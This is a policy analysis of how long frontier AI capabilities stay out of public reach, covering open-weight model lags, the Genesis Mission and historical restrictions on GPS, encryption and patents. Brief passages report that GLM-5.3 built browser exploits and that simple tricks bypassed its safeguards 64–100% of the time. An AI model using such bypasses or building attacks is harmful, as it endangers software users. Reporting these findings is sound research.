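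### AlphaFold 3

Companies have also restricted scientific models for commercial reasons. On 8 May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. They didn't release the code. Scientists could use the model only through a website, for non-commercial work, with a daily limit on predictions. The site offered a short list of small molecules, so researchers couldn't test new drugs they had designed. Isomorphic, which develops drugs, could use the full model.

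More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, partly because others could not check the published results without the code. On 11 November, 187 days after publication, DeepMind released the code and let academics apply for the trained parameters. Companies still could not use them commercially.

Competitors had begun to catch up by then. In September 2024 the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, a similar model that drug companies could use through a website. In November researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which anyone could download and use for any purpose. Isomorphic had this capability largely to itself for four to six months. DeepMind had published a detailed description of its method, which made it much easier for rivals to build similar models. A company that published nothing could probably have kept its lead longer.

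### The Genesis Mission

Experimental scientists need more than a better model, because somebody still has to grow the cells or run the experiment. A government with the same model as everyone else but many more laboratories could therefore have an advantage.

The US government's main programme for AI in science is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy runs it through its 17 national laboratories and is building a platform that connects their supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic equipment. The intended users include about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff, along with partners in universities and companies. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within ten years.

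Most of the AI comes from companies. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Google offered all 17 laboratories early access to its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and rank hypotheses. Most universities could not buy the co-scientist at the time, although Google had let researchers at a few of them test it. The agents ran on Gemini, which was on general sale, so a university with good programmers could have built something similar.

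In 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, so that scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories could use it with secret data. Universities cannot buy this service, but OpenAI also sold the same model to the public.

The laboratories have a clearer advantage in computing power. Nvidia and Oracle agreed to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory. That is more than twice as many processors as El Capitan has. Hardly any university could afford such a machine, but academics can apply for free time on several of the department's supercomputers, so the government shares some of this power with the public.

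The mission's early output was mainly agreements, equipment plans and a list of 26 scientific and technical challenges, such as making fusion energy practical sooner. The executive order allowed 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to show that the platform could work on at least one challenge. None of the mathematical results in the table came from the mission.

A national laboratory therefore has some capabilities that a university can't buy, but mostly because of its data, computing power and equipment. That could change if a company gave the laboratories an unreleased model through an existing agreement. If they used it to design new materials for a year while no university or business could buy anything comparable, the forecast would come true for materials discovery.

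## How quickly do frontier capabilities reach the public?

In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best models on sale by two to ten months, depending on the measure. If every AI company stopped selling a capability, the public could still get it once somebody released an open-weight model that had it. A government could then keep the capability to itself for a year only if open-weight developers fell further behind than they are now, or stopped releasing models. But even a short lag can mean a large loss for the public if AI is improving quickly.

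### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI made its latest general estimate in May 2026. It compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private, for the period from 1 January to 28 May. Epoch calculated it as follows:

1. For each day, find the open-weight model with the highest score so far on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
2. Look back at the models that have held the overall record, and find the last date on which the record holder was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
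3. Count the days since then. This is the lag for that day.
4. Average the lags over the whole period.

The average was four months. Over the same period, the best open-weight model averaged 8 points below the record (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The word "significantly" in the second step shortens the measured lag. Because benchmark scores are noisy, Epoch resamples its data many times, recalculates the index each time, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of these reruns. When Epoch required a strictly higher score instead, the average lag rose from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above the 150.0 GPT-5 scored in August 2025, but below the record of 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro set on 18 November 2025.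 Going by the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out. It may well pass Epoch's test against Gemini 3 Pro, which would shorten its lag.

In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models trailed closed models by about three months. It measured how long open-weight models took to match each score that closed models had reached on the index. Since January 2023 this had taken them three and a half months on average, and Epoch's 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3. The later estimate of four months falls within that interval and used a different method, so the lag may not have grown.

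The lag also varies widely around the average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for about seven weeks in 2024.

### Public and private tests

Another analysis, from about the same time as Epoch's May estimate, used 17 benchmarks instead of a single index. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed a threshold to when an open-weight model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on its release in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025.

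Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks, which fits Epoch's figures. They were eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see. Most likely, developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to well-known tests or fail to remove all the test questions from their training data. Epoch also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, so its estimate of the lag may be too low.

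The private figure could be too high, though. Private testers often use outside hosting companies so that a model's developer never sees the questions, and a host may run an open-weight model slightly badly. Some of the private tests aren't fully private, and the known leaks favour closed models. The analysts also left out many comparisons because nobody had tested all the relevant models. They let an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, make most of these decisions and overruled it in several cases.

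For games, software and science, the private figure is probably the better guide. A bank's old payment system isn't on any public benchmark, so a developer can't have tuned a model to it. The lag on real work might exceed ten months, because large AI companies learn from many business customers, but nobody has measured this well.

### Lags in cybersecurity and other fields

Most measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones are in cybersecurity, where the lag was about four to seven months in 2026. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. It performed like a closed model from February on narrow tasks, but only like one from the previous November on longer attacks against simulated networks. Large software projects are long tasks too, so open-weight models may lag further behind on them than short tests suggest.

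AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap in cybersecurity seemed to be closing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* then reported Epoch's October 2026 finding that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had the highest cyber score of any open-weight model, equal to the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so it is hard to say whether the lag grew in between.

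Cybersecurity capabilities don't clearly spread more slowly than others. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall capability and one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. By that measure, it was about six months behind overall but only about four months behind in cybersecurity.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general figures, based on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K3, had been 95 days behind at release. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December.

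The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model is released, then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch's method also includes the time between releases in its average, so it tends to give longer lags.

| Source | Date | Capability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Oct 2025 | General | About 3 months |
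| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | About spring 2026 | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | About spring 2026 | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Sept 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | Oct 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
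| Raschka | Dec 2026 | General | 3 months |

Rival companies with closed models can catch up even sooner. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI, the same as Fable 5.1. Google put Argon on general sale 42 days after Fable 5.1 came out. If Anthropic had stopped selling Fable 5.1 on its first day, the public would probably have waited six weeks for a similar model.

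### Cheaper models and smaller computers

People who are allowed to download a model may not have the hardware to run it. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, the parameters take up 550 gigabytes of memory, while a good gaming card has 24 or 32. Most people who use a model of this size will rent it from a hosting company.

Smaller models take longer to reach the same level. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best models that fit on a consumer graphics card in August 2025 were a year or less behind the frontier. Epoch's scores from May 2026 suggest that this hadn't changed much. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters, few enough for a gaming card after compression. It scored 144.9, beating Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then a year old, but not OpenAI's o3, which was then ten months old. A hobbyist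 with a good computer was therefore still ten to twelve months behind the frontier.

Prices for a fixed level of performance fall quickly. In early 2025 DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, less than two months after o1 came out. Epoch estimated in March 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4 on difficult science questions was falling about fortyfold a year. For other tasks and performance levels, the estimates ranged from ninefold to 900-fold a year. That range is too wide to support a good forecast, but even a ninefold annual fall is fast by the standards of most industries.

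At GPT-6 Astra's price, the output of OpenAI's agents in solving the Navier–Stokes problem would have cost $6.5 million. If the price of that level of performance fell ninefold in a year, the same run would cost about $720,000. If it fell fortyfold, the run would cost about $160,000, which a university department could perhaps afford. A capability that is too expensive for nearly everyone may therefore become affordable in a year or two, even if the rules on who may use it stay the same.

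The same thing can happen with dangerous capabilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, which is easier than finding a new flaw. Still, in April Anthropic had considered one model, which could build sophisticated attacks on its own, too dangerous for general sale.

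### From Anthropic's staff to everyone

The Mythos and Fable models provide the most complete record of a capability spreading from a developer's staff to anyone who wants to download a model.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff start using Claude Mythos Preview | 24 Feb | 0 |
| Selected organisations get Mythos Preview | 7 April | 42 |
| The public gets Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 105 |
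| Z.ai releases GLM-5.3 | 28 Aug | 185 |
| Moonshot releases the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 Nov | 253 |

The whole process took 253 days, or a little over eight months. Anthropic's internal use and the limited release took 105 days, and open-weight developers needed another 148 to catch up. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Fable 5 and level with Fable 5.1. Another open-weight model may have passed Fable 5 earlier, so 253 days is an upper limit.

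Fable 5 was newer than Mythos Preview and probably better, but the chain treats the two models as equally capable. An open-weight model could therefore have matched Mythos Preview before November while falling short of Fable 5.

This seems to have happened in cybersecurity. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said on 29 September that models as capable as Mythos Preview had "now arrived". Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, and simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in making unguarded models look dangerous. But CAISI published its own assessment of the model's cyber abilities, and the Firefox test also supports the main point.

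Anyone who wanted the abilities that Fable 5 blocks could therefore get something similar in late August, 143 days after Mythos Preview reached its first partners. Anthropic later restricted the stronger Mythos 5, but the weights of a comparable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out 148 days after Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, so there could still be a gap between them on harder tasks.

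If the National Security Agency had a private lead in offensive cyber work from April, open-weight models had probably erased most of that lead by the autumn. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos may still be in place in April 2027, after twelve months, but by then they will mainly limit access to a particular product. The agency may have newer, unannounced models.

### A constant lag can hide a growing gap

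A lag in months doesn't tell the public how much it is missing. For that, one has to multiply by the speed of progress:

gap = speed × lag

The record ECI score rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 13 points a year. By 9 November it had reached 174 with Claude Fable 5.2, a rate of about 27 points a year since April. These rates are rough because they depend on the choice of models, and Epoch may have revised its scores slightly between May and November. But Bogaart and colleagues also note that 174 was above the earlier trend.

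| Speed of progress | Gap with a 4-month lag | With a 6-month lag | With a 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 points a year | 4.3 points | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |
| 27 points a year | 9.0 points | 13.5 points | 22.5 points |

If the public is always six months behind, it misses 6.5 points of progress at the earlier speed and 13.5 at the later speed. The larger gap exceeds the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. To keep the gap at 6.5 points, open-weight developers would have to cut their lag to about three months.

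The formula also provides a check on Epoch's May estimate. At 13 points a year, a four-month lag should produce a gap of 4.3 points, but Epoch found 8. The stricter six-month lag fits better, since it should produce a gap of 6.5. Epoch's four-month figure treats open-weight models as having caught up when the scores are close, while its 8-point figure is the difference between the scores.

Task length shows the same effect in more familiar units. The length of software task that the best public model can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and is now roughly forty hours. A model six months behind would manage about thirteen hours, a gap of 27 hours. After one more doubling, the best model would manage eighty hours and the other about 25, so the gap would double to about 55 hours even though the lag would still be six months.

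There is fairly good evidence that progress has sped up inside at least one company. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

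Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though it thought other causes had mattered in late 2025.

The estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Measurement is also getting harder, as Kinniment and colleagues found with public models later that month.

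Even if progress is only 1.4 times as fast, a head start of 105 days, like the one Anthropic's staff had with Mythos, covers as much progress as 147 days used to. At twice the speed, it covers as much as 210 days did. Progress could also accelerate further: *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop this over the next year.

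Open-weight developers can also use AI in their research, either their own models or commercially available closed ones, so faster progress by the leader doesn't necessarily leave them further behind. But a company that keeps its best research model private can speed up its own work without speeding up theirs, and then both their lag and the speed of progress would increase.

### What if nobody can copy the model?

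All the measured lags come from a period when companies sold nearly all their best models. Open-weight developers could study these models, try them on hard problems and distil their answers. If a company withheld a model completely, open-weight developers could do none of this, and their lag might well be longer than those measured so far.

Nobody knows how much longer. In an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stage in which developers teach an existing model to do tasks better. Distillation can help a lot at this stage, but so can practice on problems whose answers a computer can check, which doesn't require another company's model. Z.ai's announcement doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

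Mythos Preview is a partial test of whether withholding a model stops others from matching it, because Anthropic never put it on general sale. Z.ai could hardly have distilled it, yet GLM-5.3 had similar cyber abilities less than five months after the first partners got access. This suggests that withholding a model doesn't stop others, but Z.ai could have learned from GPT-5.5 instead. OpenAI had begun selling that model in late April, and AISI found that it had made a similar jump in cyber ability.

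A government that had started using Mythos on 7 April would have had it 211 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released. If neither Fable 5 nor any similar closed model had been on sale, open-weight developers would have had to take another 154 days, about 73% longer, for the gap to reach twelve months. That delay would be large but not absurd if every leading company had withheld its models at once. If only one had, developers could still have copied the others' models.

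### Too few chips

Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, and they have far less computing power than their American competitors. Since 2022 about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

Chinese developers have so far managed with less computing power. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train Kimi K2.5, and it speculates that OpenAI used about eleven times as many for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 still came within two points of GPT-5 on the ECI, less than six months after GPT-5's release. Reaching a level that someone else has already reached takes less computing power, partly because the followers know that it is possible and roughly how to do it.

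Z.ai may also have kept the same base model for GLM-5.3 to save computing power, since post-training has usually needed less of it than training a new model from scratch. A developer that does this will probably need a better base model eventually. If the next big gains come mainly from much larger models, the lag could grow quickly.

A chip shortage also affects people who want to use these models. A hosting company needs expensive hardware to run a trillion-parameter model for many customers at once. Repeating a project with thousands of agents would take a great deal of that hardware, even though the model was free.

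### Will developers keep releasing open-weight models?

Some companies already release fewer open-weight models. Meta made the open-weight model that briefly matched the frontier in 2024, but Epoch lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an API. Alibaba likewise sold access to Qwen 3.6 Plus without releasing the weights. A company that gives away its best model loses customers to other firms that host it, and that loss matters more as models become more expensive to train.

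Licence conditions are a milder obstacle, since Z.ai requires a security review for GLM-5.3 only from very large hosting companies. Moonshot has at times loosened its conditions instead. Epoch lists usage restrictions on Moonshot's 2025 model Kimi K2 but none on Kimi K2.5 or K2.6.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. Such a delay does the public little harm, because people can pay to use the model in the meantime. A year's delay could be more serious, because customers could lose access to the model before the weights were published.

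Governments could also restrict open-weight releases. The White House's voluntary framework doesn't cover open-weight models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If it did, it might delay Amazon's next release, but American officials have little power over what Moonshot publishes in China. China's government could order its companies to stop releasing open-weight models, perhaps to keep a military advantage or to make foreigners pay.

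If all the Chinese developers stopped releasing models, the public would keep the ones already released, but new progress would depend on companies such as Amazon. On 3 December, Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier, which is almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro but less than half a year.

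## What happened when governments held back earlier technologies?

Governments have kept some technologies from the public for decades, but mostly ones they had built or paid for and few civilians wanted to buy. When a technology had a large civilian market, governments usually allowed the public a weaker version at first and lifted the restriction within about ten years. Frontier AI looks much more like the technologies with large civilian markets.

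### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Delivering so many keys was difficult for the armed forces, according to *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* by James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In January 1970, Ellis proved in an internal report that two people could exchange coded messages without a shared key if the recipient took part in the encryption. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973.

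In Cocks's method, the recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, keeps them private and sends out their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. If P is 5 and Q is 7, then N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. Someone who knows the two primes can work out how to reverse this, in this case by raising 18 to the fifth power and dividing by 7, which leaves a remainder of 2. Anyone can split 35 into 5 and 7, but nobody knew how to split the product of two very large primes in a reasonable time.

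Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in June 1976. In April 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case. Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of GCHQ's work, and Britain did not officially disclose it until 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ was more than six years ahead on the idea and almost three and a half on the method. For the last twenty years of secrecy, it was hiding only that it had discovered them first.

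The head start doesn't seem to have helped the British much. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that they did not see their discovery as a solution to key management and never thought of digital signatures. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Ellis's account, which starts with that problem, but Ellis doesn't mention signatures. There is no public evidence that GCHQ used the method for real work before 1977, so the case would fail the test of government use.

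### Encryption exports

After the public discovery, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption software. It treated the software as a weapon, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 it readily approved ordinary software with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student with access to about 120 computers found one such key in eight days.

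Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as an academic project, argued in court that US export rules on encryption stopped him from teaching the method, presenting it at conferences or discussing it online (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). By the late 1990s, software companies were also complaining that they were losing foreign customers to competitors with stronger products. In January 2000 the government let companies export most retail encryption products with keys of any length.

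Limits on encryption key length lasted about eight years. The government loosened them gradually, allowing 56-bit keys under certain conditions from the end of 1996 and more generally from the end of 1998. Like the 2026 order against Anthropic, the limits targeted foreigners, but companies could still sell strong encryption to Americans. The case would therefore not meet the test that no member of the public can buy comparable performance.

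### GPS

The US military built the GPS satellite navigation system and, from March 1990, deliberately made the public signal worse. A feature called Selective Availability varied the timing of the satellites' clocks, which limited civilian receivers to an accuracy of about 100 metres. Military receivers could remove the error and were accurate to about 21 metres, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995).

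The restriction soon hampered the military itself. The military did not have enough receivers for the Gulf War, so it ordered more than 8,000 from commercial suppliers, according to the Air Force Reserve Command. Spirent's *Selective Availability a Bad Memory for GPS Developers and Users* reports that the degradation stopped from August 1990 to July 1991, presumably so that soldiers could rely on those receivers.

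Civilians then found a way around the deliberate error in the GPS signal. They put a receiver at a point whose exact position they knew, measured the error and broadcast a correction to other receivers nearby. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) explains that this cancelled the degradation. The US Coast Guard set up its own correction service while another part of the government was still degrading the signal.

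In 1995 a National Research Council committee recommended that the government immediately stop degrading the civilian GPS signal. It argued that an enemy capable of using GPS-guided weapons could also use broadcast corrections to restore the signal's accuracy, and that Russia's navigation system offered everyone an undegraded signal. The Pentagon replied that using corrections took more effort and skill, and that it could jam or destroy the stations that broadcast them. The committee preferred to jam all satellite navigation in a war zone and leave signals elsewhere unaffected.

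The government took five years to act on this advice. On 1 May 2000, Clinton announced in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that the degradation would end that night. By then the military could block GPS in a single region, and officials expected the change to have little effect on national security. At a station in Kentucky, the radius containing 95% of position readings shrank from 45 metres to 6.3 metres, according to *Data From the First Week*. The restriction had been in force for a little over nine years, not counting the pause. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next satellites without the feature, according to *Selective Availability*.

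### Satellite photographs

Commercial satellite photography is the closest of these cases to the forecast about AI. A private American company launched the satellite GeoEye-1 in 2008. Its cameras could record details 41 centimetres across. The US government got pictures that sharp, but the company's licence required it to reduce the detail to 50 centimetres for ordinary customers. The Commerce Department relaxed the limit in June 2014, after American companies complained that it would cost them business as foreign satellites improved.

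For more than five years, a government used a private company's product at a quality the public could not buy. But the difference was small. A map-maker could work nearly as well with the 50-centimetre pictures, and aeroplanes could take sharper ones in most countries.

Pictures of Israel had a stricter limit. A 1996 law barred American companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those available from foreign companies. The limit was meant to relax whenever foreign satellites improved, but officials kept it at two metres until 2020, even though a French company had been selling much sharper pictures for about eight years.

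### Nuclear weapons

American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from its creation, even if a private citizen works it out alone. This "born secret" rule dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but Mark and Scher point out that physicists had begun keeping secrets before the government did. Led by Leo Szilard, they withheld papers that might have helped Nazi Germany build a bomb. One of these papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong result, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

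In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland used interviews and public sources to write an article for the magazine *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked publication in March. The government dropped its case in September, after a newspaper had printed a letter with similar information, and the article appeared in November. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule was constitutional.

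No private group is known to have built a nuclear weapon, before or after Morland's article. The hardest part is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes huge plants to produce. Designing a bomb is easier. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public information, and they had a credible design within three years. Secrecy has probably helped keep bombs out of private hands for eighty years, though the shortage of material has mattered more. But the Soviet Union, which had its own plants and good spies, took only four years to catch up with the United States.

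### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American defence agencies stop inventors from publishing their work. Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the Patent Office checks applications against a secret list of sensitive subjects and sends possible matches to an agency. The 1971 list, now public, included solar generators and inflatable boats. If the agency thinks publication would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to tell nobody. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely.

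At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force (Aftergood, *Invention Secrecy Activity*). The patent attorney Hansen gives a more recent figure of 6,543 in *Your patent sucks* (2026). In the five years to September 2024, the government issued 674 new orders and lifted only 81. At the 2024 rate of forty a year, lifting the existing orders would take about 160 years, by which time few of the inventions would be worth anything. When the Federation of American Scientists (2018) asked whether any invention released that year had since received a patent, the Patent Office had no record of one.

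Most of these orders cover work by the government or its contractors. Only 76 of the 674 new orders were imposed on private inventors, and Hansen counts another 18 in fiscal 2025.

During the Second World War, the US government ordered secrecy for more than 11,000 inventions, about one patent application in 25 (Gross, 2022, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*). Any one of four reviewing agencies could have an order imposed, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office lifted it early, so officials tended to favour secrecy. In November 1945 the government cancelled nearly all the orders at once. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear technology.

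Gross finds that the secrecy worked. New technical terms from the secret patents rarely appeared in print until the war ended. But affected companies moved their research into other fields, and later inventors built less on patents that had been secret for a long time. A company under a secrecy order could often use its invention only internally, much as an AI company does with an unreleased model.

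| Technology | What the public lacked | Who had it | How long | What ended or preserved the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | The idea and the first methods | GCHQ | 6 years for the idea, about 3.5 for RSA | Academics found it independently |
| Strong encryption software | Foreigners could not buy it from American companies | The US government and American customers | About 8 years of limits on key length, which rose from 40 to 56 bits | Foreign competition, internet commerce and lawsuits |
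| Accurate GPS | Accuracy better than about 100 metres | The US military and its allies | About 9 years | Correction signals, civilian demand and regional jamming |
| Sharp satellite photographs | Detail finer than 50 centimetres | The US government | More than 5 years | Foreign competition and lobbying |
| Nuclear weapons | Official designs and bomb material | Nine states | More than 80 years so far | Scarce material and secrecy law preserve it |
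| Secret patents | The invention and any products based on it | The inventor and government agencies | Usually years, sometimes decades | The end of the war; since then, yearly renewal preserves most orders |

### What made restrictions last

The longest restrictions covered things that only governments would buy. A company that makes parts for nuclear warheads has one customer and loses nothing by refusing all others. The US government was GeoEye's largest customer and had helped pay for the satellite, but GeoEye also wanted to sell to others. AI companies have millions of customers, and no agency could easily replace that revenue.

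Scarce materials matter even more, and here AI resembles nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher suggest that chips may become the fissile material of the future and that advances in algorithms correspond to nuclear science. The comparison fits training frontier models quite well, since only a few organisations have enough chips, but it doesn't fit using them, because a trained model can run on far fewer chips and anyone with its parameters can copy them. A government could therefore use the chip shortage to limit who builds frontier models, but this would help much less once somebody had released one.

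A secret is also easier to keep when nobody else is close to discovering it. GCHQ kept its secret only until academics became interested in the same problem. In AI, rivals usually catch up within months, so a restriction on one company would have to end soon or extend to its rivals, including some in China.

Civilian demand seldom ended a restriction quickly, but it gave many people a reason to fight it or find ways around it. Pilots, surveyors and shipping companies wanted accurate GPS, and Weeden (2025) cites an estimate that by 2019 GPS had brought the United States more than $1.4 trillion in economic benefits. There was no comparable civilian demand for hydrogen bombs. Demand for AI that writes software is already large, and games are made almost entirely to entertain the public. Demand for scientific discoveries is more mixed, because a new drug has a huge market while very few people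 have a legitimate use for a method of breaking codes.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The US government built GPS and the first nuclear weapons, so it had them before anyone else and could decide when, if ever, to share them. Frontier AI, by contrast, is built by private companies that sell it to a mass market. A government that wants to keep a capability to itself has to take it away from people who already expect to buy it, or persuade a company to give up the sales. This is probably the main reason the government-requested limit on GPT-5.6 lasted thirteen days, while the degradation of GPS lasted nine years.

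A hosted AI model is easier to restrict than encryption software was, because the company hosting it can switch it off, whereas no government could take back an encryption program once someone had posted it online. The military had similar control over the GPS signal, which it could degrade for the whole world at once. AI also improves much faster than GPS did, so the public could lose a great deal from even a one-year delay, whereas it lost very little by waiting five years for slightly sharper photographs.

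The older restrictions also each applied to a single technology. Officials could degrade GPS without affecting telephones, whereas holding back a general AI model affects everything it can do. A safeguarded version is a bit like the civilian GPS signal, useful to most people but worse than what the government has.

### A base rate

In four of the six cases, the government used something for more than a year that the public could not get: accurate GPS, sharp satellite photographs, nuclear weapons and at least some secret patents. But two-thirds is useless as a base rate, because these cases are famous for their restrictions, and the sample leaves out technologies that the government never restricted, such as the spreadsheet.

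Patent records are better for this purpose because they include inventions that governments did not restrict. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports that about 50 of the 600,000 applications a year receive a secrecy order. That figure looks out of date, since Aftergood lists 356 new orders in fiscal 2024, or about one application in 1,700. Of the applications that the military reviewed in the 1990s, 5 to 10% received secrecy orders.

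A reasonable starting point is therefore 5 to 10% for a technology with obvious military uses, and well under 1% for one without. These rough figures may be too high for AI because a secrecy order covers one invention, and the public may be able to buy another that does the same job. They may also be too low because companies often keep their methods secret instead of patenting them, as AI companies do with many of theirs.

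The list also leaves out every secret that a government has successfully kept. Ellis wrote that cryptographers normally reveal their secrets only when there is nothing more to gain from keeping them. Schneier noted that even after GCHQ's announcement, outsiders did not know whether the NSA had discovered public-key cryptography before the British told it. If the public record showed one lasting restriction among twenty sensitive technologies, and a second restricted technology remained secret, the true rate would be two in twenty-one, or almost 10% instead of 5%.

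However, the hidden cases are probably not a random sample. A secret is easiest to keep when few people have discovered it and it has no market, as with a mathematical method for breaking codes. The correction for secrets that remain hidden should therefore be larger for scientific discovery than for software, and close to zero for games.

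## How have earlier predictions of withholding fared?

People have predicted since at least 2022 that AI companies would share less with the public. They were right that companies would become more secretive and keep stronger models for themselves, but wrong that the public would stop getting new frontier models. In 2026, forecasters tended to overestimate how long everyone else would wait for a capability that one company had.

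### Predictions from 2022 to 2024

An early forecast concerned what companies publish, not what they sell. *Publication decisions for large language models, and their impacts* (Cottier, 2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 21 December 2022, predicted that leading developers would reveal less and less about their models, to protect their lead and their commercial secrets. The forecast covered Google, DeepMind (then a separate laboratory) and OpenAI. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a summary of the same project, gives it a probability of 70%.

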